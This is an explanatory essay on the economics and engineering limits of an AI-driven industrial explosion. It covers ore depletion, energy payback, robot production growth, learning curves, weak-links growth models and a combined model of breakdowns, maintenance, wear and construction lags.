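Some problems were specific to the site. In Arizona, an outside company, Linde, supplies the process gases that TSMC handles in-house in Taiwan. An outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the plant and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. TSMC still hires people to solve such problems locally. *YED*, a TSMC job advertisement for its third Arizona plant, is for an engineer in the department that reduces defects and improves yield.

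Even at an established plant, staff sometimes have to relearn how their machines behave. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, returned to normal production after an earthquake in July 2026, but TrendForce reports that the plant may still lose output while staff recalibrate equipment and check that it meets specifications.

Standardization helps most where engineers can control the surroundings. A chip plant filters its air, purifies its water and holds its temperature steady, so two plants thousands of miles apart can be nearly the same inside. A robot assembly plant should be even easier to standardize, because it tolerates much larger variations in these conditions. A mine cannot be standardized this way because every ore body has its own shape and chemistry, and some of this variation carries over to the plants that process the ore.

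Having many similar plants would also make local problems easier to recognize. If a fault affects one plant in a hundred, a company with a thousand plants has probably seen it about ten times, and AI could compare a new plant's sensor readings with those cases. The company would have fewer records of faults that develop with age, because few of its plants would be old.

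## Whether doubling times lengthen as industry grows

Learning the quirks of a new site takes about the same time whether industry is small or large. Shortages of ore, fuel or sunlight get worse as industry expands, so they could make each doubling take longer than the last. Experience has the opposite effect, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it.

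### Poorer ore

Miners dig the richest deposits first. Copper ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent today. When the copper content halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for the same metal, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that each halving also doubles the capital needed per tonne of copper. Since nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the economy's equipment takes about as much copper as people have mined so far.

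The table gives Binder's estimates of mining capital per tonne, relative to today, once the economy has grown by the factor at the top.

| Metal | Twofold economy | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Dysprosium is a rare-earth metal that helps magnets in compact electric motors withstand heat. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted. Motors can use other magnets, but the usual substitute stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

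The capital needed per tonne of copper rises with roughly the square root of the economy's size, but this pattern probably ends when the economy reaches about ten times its current size. An economy that large would need about 7.2 billion tonnes more copper, and geologists estimate that ore contains only 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits. Below a grade of about 0.1 percent, most copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock minerals instead of forming separate grains, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder estimates that the ore grade would be 0.15 percent in a tenfold economy and agrees that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down there.

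### How much mining matters

Binder argues that even large increases in mining costs do little to slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. His model supports this for metals. The table shows the doubling times implied by his growth rates, before accounting for construction lags.

| Mining capital relative to today | Only copper, nickel, lead and zinc affected | All mining affected, including oil and gas |
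|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 years | 0.88 years |
| 2 | 0.88 years | 1.0 years |
| 5 | 0.89 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 0.90 years | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 0.92 years | 4.2 years |

Making copper and the three similar metals 20 times as capital-intensive adds only about two weeks to the doubling time. For realistic declines in all metal ores over the first several doublings, Binder estimates that the growth rate falls by about 0.02 a year, which adds about a week.

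The small share no longer prevents a large slowdown when costs rise hundreds of times. If the trend in the middle column continued, a hundredfold increase would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.1 years, and a thousandfold increase to more than three years. Ore below 0.1 percent could have that effect if capital costs rose as much as energy use. The slowdown would therefore be slight for about three doublings and could then become severe, unless industry had stopped relying on copper.

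Aluminum can replace copper in motors and transformers as well as in wires. The aluminum versions are about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which is acceptable in a factory but awkward in a robot's wrist. The seabed could also supply copper and nickel. One region of the Pacific holds about 230 million tonnes of copper, roughly a tenth of what geologists have identified on land, and about twice as much nickel as the known land reserves. As of 2025, nobody was mining it commercially.

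In the last column, mining matters much more than its share of output suggests, mostly because oil and gas production needs so much equipment per dollar of output.

### Running out of oil

People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that it took about 500 billion barrels to build the world's present equipment and buildings. Building the additional capital for an economy four times as large would take three times that much, which would use all the remaining oil and leave none for trucks, ships and chemicals. When Binder includes those uses, each addition equal to today's capital stock takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in less than two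 years.

Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. Coal could last much longer, and companies already make liquid fuel from it, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore models economies that run entirely on electricity from a single source. With the costs projected for 2030 and no construction lags, the growth rate is 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 for today's mix of fuels. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so an economy that relied on solar alone would grow more slowly than 0.45 a year. A mix of electricity sources could allow faster growth.

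Binder's headline rate of 0.59 doesn't fully include this slowdown. He allows for both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital for mining, which lowers the rate only to 0.70 before lags, while his own electrified economies grow at 0.45 to 0.50. With his average lag of three and a half months, those economies grow at 0.40 to 0.44 and double every 1.6 to 1.7 years instead of every 1.2.

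The switch to solar power lowers the growth rate once. After that, the economy can double in size and still grow at the same rate, as long as it has land and materials for more panels. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. That is true of oil and probably of copper, but it doesn't rule out an economy that uses other resources.

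### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to generate the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than one divided by the payback time, or 10% a day, because at that rate all the energy goes into making more panels.

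A commenter under the Forethought note cited a review that put the payback time of solar panels at 1 to 4 years, depending on the type. The commenter concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and longer if it needed storage to run machines that cannot stop at night, such as aluminum smelters. That minimum is slightly too high. If new panels start producing power immediately, the shortest doubling time is 0.69 times the payback time, or about 0.7 to 2.8 years.

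The upper end of that range is also out of date. The review appeared in 2015, and manufacturers have since made panels thinner and more efficient. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the energy payback time of today's large solar installations at about a year. Binder's calculation from input-output tables, which follows energy use through the whole supply chain, gives 1.6 years. With a payback time of 1.6 years, the shortest possible doubling time would be 1.1 years, or 1.4 years when the model includes all the other equipment the economy needs.

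Studies of payback time can be hard to compare because many count each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel a power station would have burned to produce it. This convention shortens the calculated payback time, but it is less relevant to an economy that has stopped burning fuel.

Another commenter replied that no law of physics requires a payback time of a year, since some living plants double within a day or two. The first commenter agreed that the payback time could fall a lot, but expected fragility to limit how far, because a panel that cannot survive a windstorm is useless.

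Binder has sketched a solar panel that would last one year instead of 25. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the system would generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to make. Counting the factories that make it and the time to build them, the system could double in 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, it could double in about a month, not counting construction time.

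Nobody has built this system. It depends on a type of solar cell that companies don't yet make at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder developed the design with the help of the AI model Claude. He also finds that the rest of industry would grow much more slowly than this system, even if energy were free. With today's machinery and no need for offices, its shortest doubling time would be about five and a half months.

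Even with thinner panels, the supply of sunlight would limit industry's growth. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder's panels could supply about 6,000 if they covered all land. That is 330 times as much, or a little over eight doublings. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, which would allow about nine doublings. To grow a thousandfold, industry would therefore have to use less energy per unit of output or get the extra energy from nuclear power or space. Davidson and Hadshar warn that generating much more energy on Earth than it receives from the sun would make the planet too hot to live on.

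### Growth of small and large robot industries

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production of five kinds of robot grew between 2022 and 2025.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

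The two smallest industries grow fastest, but size alone doesn't explain the differences. Companies make almost 60 times as many wheeled robots as robotic arms, yet production of wheeled robots doubles more than twice as fast. Arms are the oldest product of the five, and most factories that can use today's versions already have them. When China expanded its manufacturing in the 2010s, production of arms sped up again after a long plateau. This suggests that a lack of customers had been limiting production.

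The humanoid figure is a poor guide to future growth. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers still want humanoids for research or publicity. In one scenario, Denain and Rivière themselves assume that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027.

### What wartime production shows

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how fast production can grow when demand doesn't limit it. The table lists the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after demand surged, and the doubling time that the later factor implies.

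| Product | Before | After | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

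In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Production of robotic arms, for example, grows by about 9 percent a year, a multiplier of 1.09. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives growth of 52 percent a year, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives about 140 percent. Production would then double in 10 to 20 months instead of eight years.

The wartime record is good evidence that demand limits the growth of most mature products. American and Soviet factories sustained rapid growth for years, and production collapsed as soon as the orders stopped. But governments achieved this growth partly by taking over existing industry, for example by converting car plants to make military vehicles. Tank production could double in six months because tank makers drew on a steel industry that was already enormous and did not have to double with them.

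Humanoids will run into the same constraint. The world makes enough high-precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year, or five doublings above 2025 production. At six months per doubling, manufacturers would reach that limit in two and a half years, and production could then grow only as fast as the supply of gearboxes. If demand surged at the end of 2027, the wartime multipliers would imply 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After checking factories and components, Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

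Growth in a small industry therefore tends to slow as its demand catches up with what its suppliers can produce. In an industrial explosion, the suppliers would be expanding too, at a rate set by how quickly the whole system can copy itself. None of these examples measures that rate, because people and existing factories did most of the work.

### Learning curves

A learning curve is the regular fall in a product's unit cost each time the total number ever made doubles. Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*. At that rate, the price halves after about three doublings.

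If robots and factories take half as much labor, materials and machine time to build, the same industry can build twice as many and its growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. The estimates range from 1 to 2.5 for various kinds of hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy, and are about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips were an exception, needing only 0.2. From these estimates, they judge that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

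Suppose the first doubling takes a year and learning makes each later one shorter than the one before by a constant percentage. Ten doublings then take 5.8 years if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, 4.4 years if it doubles after every three, and 2 years if it doubles after every one. Without learning, they would take ten years. Even the slowest of these learning rates would more than offset the effect of declining metal ores over the first few doublings.

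However, the whole system has to become cheaper. Robots are only a small part of what has to be copied, so rapid improvement in robots would barely affect growth if construction and machinery improved slowly. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any type of equipment that improves slowly as more of it is produced could become a bottleneck.

The historical data also measure total cost, much of which was labor. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast the American economy could have grown at various dates if labor had been free. This maximum rate has more than halved since 1947. The economy grew about ninefold over the same period, a little over three doublings, and the economy-wide estimate implies that this growth should have roughly doubled the rate. Firms did get better at production, but mainly by replacing workers with more machinery, and machines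 take longer to copy themselves when each unit of output needs more machinery.

Binder sees this as a reason for optimism, because a robot economy could return to some of the older methods. Its engineers would also have a strong incentive to save on machinery instead of labor. That seems reasonable, but the fall since 1947 makes past learning curves weak evidence of how quickly such savings would come.

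### Whether a more capable AI learns faster

A commenter on the Forethought note argued that learning curves should be steeper for superintelligent AI, which would need fewer experiments than people to find the same improvement. Davidson suggested a one-time gain instead. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot built, it would reach after 10 billion robots the doubling time that people would reach after 100 billion. From then on, costs would fall by the same percentage with each doubling as they would for people.

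If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, learning ten times as much from each unit gives a one-time cost cut of about half. Raising the rate from 20 to 30 percent per doubling saves less at first but more after about six doublings. After ten doublings, costs are 5 percent of their original level with the one-time cut and 3 percent with the higher rate.

Davidson objected that a permanently steeper curve would require AI's advantage to keep growing. In this example, AI would have to learn about 60 times as much per unit as people over ten doublings, and about 4,000 times as much over twenty.

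The commenter replied with a thought experiment about ten-year-olds who make robots with their parents' money. If Davidson were right, the children would match a good company's costs after building enough extra robots. Davidson thought they would get stuck early, perhaps without ever making a working robot. The commenter said that this was how extreme ratios arise, because one learner stops improving while the other continues. Modern engineers can design a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures.

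Davidson conceded that learning curves probably flatten as a technology approaches its limits, until research opens up a new approach. He also accepted that AI might learn thousands of times as much per unit as people do, with the gain coming either all at once or gradually, which would look like a steeper learning curve. Neither side had data showing how large the advantage would be.

Some limits apply no matter how good the learner is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that the best steel and aluminum plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Energy use per tonne can therefore fall by at most about half, although engineers could still design machines that need less metal.

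Davidson and Hadshar's own extrapolation also shows why doubling times cannot keep shortening forever. They continue the trend until there are a billion times as many humanoid robots as now. At the most aggressive learning rate, the robot population then doubles in less than a second. They suggest days or weeks as a more realistic limit, based on how fast insects and rats reproduce.

Learning would probably outweigh depletion while industry was still far from the sunlight limit. If a solar-powered economy started with a doubling time of 1.7 years and had a learning rate at the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, eight doublings would take about 9 years, compared with about 14 without any learning. In both cases, industry would grow to about 250 times its starting size before a shortage of land for solar panels slowed it, provided it had found substitutes for copper.

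## Economists on diminishing returns and tasks that stay slow

Shortages of ore and sunlight are examples of a general problem that economists call diminishing returns. If one input to production stays fixed, adding more of the others helps less and less. In modern industry, the fixed input is usually labor. A related objection is that the slowest tasks limit output, so machines that do most jobs very well may still raise output only a little.

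### Why adding machines stops working

A workshop with ten workers and ten lathes gains little from an eleventh lathe. In the standard growth model,

output = K^0.35 × L^0.65

K is the stock of equipment and buildings, and L is the amount of labor. The exponent on K, 0.35, is roughly the share of American business income that has gone to owners of capital since 1950. If L stays fixed, doubling K raises output by only 27 percent, so output per unit of capital falls by 36 percent.

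Growth slows as a result, because new machines have to come out of output. If people reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the equipment wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

g = s × (output/K) − d

Suppose equipment is worth 2.5 years of output, 5 percent of it wears out each year, and people reinvest 20 percent of output. The stock of equipment then grows by 3 percent a year at first, but growth stops once equipment is worth four years of output. By then the stock has doubled, but output is only 29 percent higher. If people reinvest half of output instead, the stock first grows by 15 percent a year, but it still stops growing when output is a little over twice its original level.

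Full automation removes this limit because robots are machines that supply labor. Doubling the stock of equipment, including robots, also doubles the labor, so output per machine stays the same. In the second example, growth would continue at 15 percent a year. Binder's rates are higher because his economy reinvests everything, builds few houses or shops, and runs its machines for longer.

Other inputs could still be fixed in supply. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of an economics journal, points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources. If land had a weight of 0.05 in the formula, a thousandfold increase in everything else would lower output per machine by about 29 percent. This slowdown is modest, but the formula assumes that industry can economize on land fairly easily.

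Permits could be a stricter limit. If officials approved only 1,000 new plants a year, the number of plants would grow by 10 percent a year when there were 10,000 and by 1 percent when there were 100,000.

### The Soviet experience

The Soviet Union invested heavily for decades, but its growth slowed. In *Soviet Postwar Economic Growth and Capital-Labor Substitution* (1970), the economist Martin Weitzman traced the slowdown in industry to a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that machines could not easily take the place of workers. He estimated the elasticity at about 0.4, below the value of one that the standard formula assumes.

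The table shows what that difference means if the number of workers is fixed and capital initially earns 35 percent of income.

| Equipment, relative to the start | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 4 times | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| 8 times | 2.07 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.33 |

William Easterly and Stanley Fischer reached a similar conclusion in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), using data up to 1987. They found that the Soviet Union relied on investment no more than Japan or South Korea did, but its returns to capital fell more sharply. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was one, however, the same data imply that technical progress slowed, which bad planning and weak incentives could explain.

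A robot economy could make more workers as well as more lathes, while Soviet planners could order only more lathes. The amount of equipment per worker, human or robot, would therefore not have to rise. Even South Korea, at the peak of its boom, expanded its physical capital by only about 13.2 percent a year, according to the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. At that rate, capital takes more than five years to double.

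Investment also has a different effect when labor can be manufactured. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, investors put a fixed share of today's GDP into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of GDP, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1 percent. Investing more makes the first doubling happen sooner but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

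Even an automated economy could waste investment on the wrong factories, as the Soviet Union did. And if robots could not do some of the work, the people who did it would become the scarce input, as Soviet workers did.

### The weak-links model

Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, study that second possibility in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026). In their model, production requires a fixed list of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another. For example, extra welding cannot make up for missing wiring. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so output depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, or "weak links."

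Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP by their rough estimate, and automating all of it would raise output by 19 percent. (The paper has 18, apparently a rounding slip.)

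These results depend heavily on the elasticity, σ. For cognitive work, the gain is 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and 238 percent if it is 0.75. Nobody has measured σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti base their value on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power, which is what a low elasticity predicts.

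The 19 percent gain from automating cognitive work is also based on the assumption that nothing else changes. The gain would be 48 percent if the displaced office workers took up the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, and 138 percent if the amount of equipment also doubled. The full model allows workers to move and equipment to accumulate, so its projections are a better guide than the 19 percent figure.

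To fit the model to history, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks that American businesses need and estimate how many were automated in each decade. The automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed.

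Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic." If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would be 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

They also found that as automation spread machines over more tasks, the effective contribution of each unit of capital fell by about 1 percent a year, roughly halving since 1950. This is consistent with the fall in Binder's maximum growth rate since 1947.

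### Checking the 4 percent figure

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarizes the paper as suggesting that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040. The abstract of the February version, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, compares output in 2040 with what it would have been if growth had not accelerated, rather than with output in 2026. If income per person would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, it would be about 37 percent higher in 2040 than in 2026 with the 4 percent gain included.

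The number has also changed between versions. The table includes Jones and Tonetti's January slides (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026), their March paper, and the slides Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026).

| Version | Above trend in 2040, if past patterns continue | Above trend in 2060, if past patterns continue | 2040 income if all machines improve like computers |
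|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | Not modeled |
| March | 3% | 13% | 2.4 times trend |
| May | 4% | 15% | 3.2 times trend |

The small gains in the middle columns assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Under that assumption, growth in the March paper rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. The last column assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In that case, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means only that the model has broken down, but growth would be extremely fast before then.

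The long-run results are even more sensitive. In the January baseline, the share of tasks done by people shrinks but never reaches zero, and income becomes infinite after about 178 years. In March, with the elasticity cut from 0.5 to 0.3, growth in the same baseline never exceeds 19 percent a year. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk by the two economists, Balsinde (2026) describes their result as explosive growth with a 75-year delay.

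If past patterns continue, growth over those 75 years looks almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3 percent of them. Decades of slow growth would therefore not rule out a later explosion.

### If people still do one task in 20

Binder replied that if people still did one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This assumes that workers would move to the remaining tasks. For example, if robots took over the jobs of 95 out of every 100 workers, those 95 would join the five doing work that robots cannot do, so 20 times as many people would be doing that work.

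This calculation assumes that every unit of output needs as much human work as before, which makes it conservative in one respect. In the weak-links model, with an elasticity of 0.3 and unlimited output from the machines, total output could rise by another factor of 3.6 (20^(0.3/0.7)).

The table shows how the limit depends on the share of today's human work that robots cannot do. The last column uses Binder's headline doubling time of 1.2 years and ignores the slower first doubling.

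| Human work that robots cannot do | Growth before labor runs short | Years to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 5-fold | 3 |
| One twentieth | 20-fold | 5 |
| One hundredth | 100-fold | 8 |
| One thousandth | 1,000-fold | 12 |

Growth can continue past the limit, but it then depends on how fast robots take over the remaining tasks. Doubling output every year would require halving the human work per unit of output every year. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, growth would be about 1.7 percent, or 2.4 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. The last tasks would presumably be the hardest, but Binder expects engineers to have automated them by the time output has grown 20-fold. By his figures, that gives them about five years after growth reaches full speed, plus the several years of changeover before that.

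It also matters whether "one task in 20" means 5 percent of all tasks or 5 percent of the tasks people do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do 81 percent of all tasks. If people kept 5 percent of all tasks, they would still do about a quarter of their current tasks, and labor would run short before output had grown fourfold.

The twentyfold figure also assumes that every displaced worker can and will do the remaining work. If only half of them did, the limit would be about tenfold, and if only a tenth did, it would be about threefold. Some would lack the skill, and others would retire or take jobs caring for people. Training also takes time, and a four-year apprenticeship lasts more than three doublings at Binder's rate. Lee thinks AI could direct human workers through an earpiece, and this might shorten the training considerably.

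Human work per unit of output might also rise. For example, poorer mines might need more human inspectors per tonne of metal. If this work rose by 20 percent per unit of output with each doubling, labor would run short after about elevenfold growth. If people worked half as many hours because they had become rich, every limit in the table would be halved.

Lee objects that the remaining tasks, such as mining and replacing cables, are scattered. In his debate with Cotra, he says that robots may do 99 percent of a job but still need a person on site for the last 1 percent, so a mine in Chile may still need someone in Chile.

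This matters most at small sites. If robots can do all but 5 percent of the work at a mine that employs 200 people, the mine still needs ten people, as in Binder's calculation. A site that employed ten people would need only half of one person's working time, but keeping someone there around the clock takes 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. If every site were like that, labor would run short after output had grown only 2.4-fold. Industry could avoid some of the problem by building large sites and sharing technicians among small ones.

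Lee doesn't know whether a modern civilization would still need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people for such tasks. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so one in 20 is 180 million. Even needing the low hundreds of millions would be compatible with something like Binder's twentyfold growth, if most other workers could move to where the work was.

### Disagreements about whether automation will be complete

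Coey thinks economists and AI optimists talk past each other because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints, and their models contain little that is specific to AI. A growth economist ten years ago would have recognized the building blocks of the weak-links model. The model relies on decades of data, whereas optimists think the last three to five years have changed what to expect.

Coey suggests several changes to the model, all of which would probably make growth faster. New ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, but companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers that companies can copy, and no way for AI to speed up AI research in particular. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models that include them, and he doesn't estimate how much difference they would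 make.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, an investor who blogs about AI, attributes the disagreement almost entirely to timing. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor, and that the same model would produce fast growth given faster automation.

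When machines can do every task, the Jones and Tonetti formula makes output proportional to capital, and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti therefore agree with Binder about the consequences of full automation. They disagree with the optimists about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. Jones writes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

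Some of those tasks have little to do with industry. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, including running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Like the haircuts and babysitting that Binder sets aside, these count toward GDP but not physical output. Another of their examples, rewiring a renovated building, is much closer to the kind of work an industrial explosion would need.

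The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, raising productivity by about 1 percent in total. Binder objects that an estimate of this size, by a Nobel laureate he doesn't name, essentially holds AI at its 2023 abilities for ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year. Both estimates are for a decade in which people still do most of the work, so neither shows how fast industry would grow if robots did all of it.

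## The engineering objections combined in one calculation

Breakdowns, maintenance, wear and slow factory start-ups mostly slow growth without stopping it when considered separately. Their combined effect could be much larger, because each one reduces what is left after the others.

The model below puts the engineering objections into one equation. It is only an illustration, because the inputs are round numbers and nobody has fitted the equation to data.

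### One equation and three cases

g × e^(gτ) = b × A × (1 − m) − d

Here, b is the gross replication rate of equipment that is always fit to work, A is availability, m is the share of output that goes into maintenance, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. The right-hand side is the growth rate with no lag, and a lag of τ years lowers it to g.

All three cases use b = 0.9, which is close to the value from Binder's data. His growth rate at emergency utilization, before lags and extra mining costs, is 0.79 a year, and adding back about 0.1 for wear gives roughly 0.9.

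| | No drag except wear | Moderate losses | Heavy losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability (A) | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Output spent on maintenance (m) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Equipment worn out each year (d) | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Lag (τ) | None | 1 year | 2 years |
| Growth rate without the lag | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Growth rate with the lag (g) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Doubling time | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 6.7 years |
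| Lifetime replication number | 9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The heavy case is very pessimistic. Its availability is below the 70 to 72 percent of the troubled South African welding cell, and its maintenance takes several times the 6 percent of GDP that Canada used to spend. The two-year lag corresponds to factories that take two years to build and another two to reach full output. Industry would still grow by about 10 percent a year, much faster than the world economy does now. A thousandfold expansion would take 67 years, compared with nine in the first case.

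The equation assumes that replacements for worn-out machines arrive without delay. If they take as long to arrive as other new machines, the doubling times rise to 2.3 years in the moderate case and 9.2 years in the heavy one.

### Why the losses are worse together

The next table starts from the first case and changes one input at a time to its heavy value.

| Change | Doubling time | Slowdown |
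|---|---|---|
| Availability falls to 60% | 1.6 years | 1.8 times |
| Maintenance takes 30% of output | 1.3 years | 1.5 times |
| Wear rises to 25% a year | 1.1 years | 1.2 times |
| Lag of two years | 1.8 years | 2.1 times |
| Availability, maintenance and wear together | 5.4 years | 6.3 times |
| All four together | 6.7 years | 7.7 times |

Low availability, maintenance and wear together cut the growth rate from 0.9 a year to 0.13. Breakdowns account for 0.36 of the drop, maintenance for 0.16 and wear for 0.25. The resulting slowdown is almost twice the factor of 3.4 that multiplying their separate effects would give, because wear of 0.25 a year is about 28 percent of the original rate but two-thirds of the 0.38 left after breakdowns and maintenance.

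On its own, the lag is the most harmful of the four changes, yet it adds little once growth is already slow.

### Close to zero growth

Growth stops when b × A × (1 − m) equals d. If 25 percent of equipment wears out each year (d = 0.25), this happens when A × (1 − m) falls to about 0.28, for example if machines work half the time and maintenance takes 44 percent of their output. In the heavy case, A × (1 − m) is 0.42, so losing another third of output would stop growth. If only 10 percent of equipment wore out each year, A × (1 − m) could fall to 0.11 before growth stopped.

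The next table varies availability in the heavy case and leaves everything else the same.

| Availability | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 years |
| 70% | 4.8 years |
| 60% | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 12 years |
| 45% | 22 years |
| 42% | 49 years |
| Below 39.7% | never |

Growth here is the small difference between two much larger rates, production and loss. At 50 percent availability, machines build new machines equal to 31.5 percent of the stock each year and 25 percent of the stock is lost, so the stock grows by 6.5 percent. At 45 percent availability, production falls by only a tenth, but growth falls by almost half and the doubling time nearly doubles.

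Forecasts are therefore much less certain in this region. If engineers know availability only to within 10 percentage points, the doubling time could be between 1.9 and 2.4 years in the moderate case and between 4.8 and 12 years in the heavy case.

In the heavy case, raising availability to its moderate value of 80 percent speeds up growth the most, cutting the doubling time from 6.7 years to 3.9. Reducing wear to its moderate value cuts it to 4.2 years, and reducing maintenance cuts it to 4.5. Halving the lag to one year saves only about seven months. An economy near the threshold gains more from machines that last longer and break down less than from faster construction, which helps most when growth is already fast.

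### Reinvesting half of output

So far, everything the machines make has gone back into production. If people instead consume half of what remains after maintenance, the doubling time rises to 2.0 years in the first case and 5.1 years in the moderate case. In the heavy case, the stock shrinks, because half of 0.38 is less than the 0.25 that wears out.

To keep the stock from shrinking, an economy must save at least 11 percent of its output in the first case, 25 percent in the moderate case and 66 percent in the heavy case. An economy physically able to grow could therefore fail to do so because its people saved too little.

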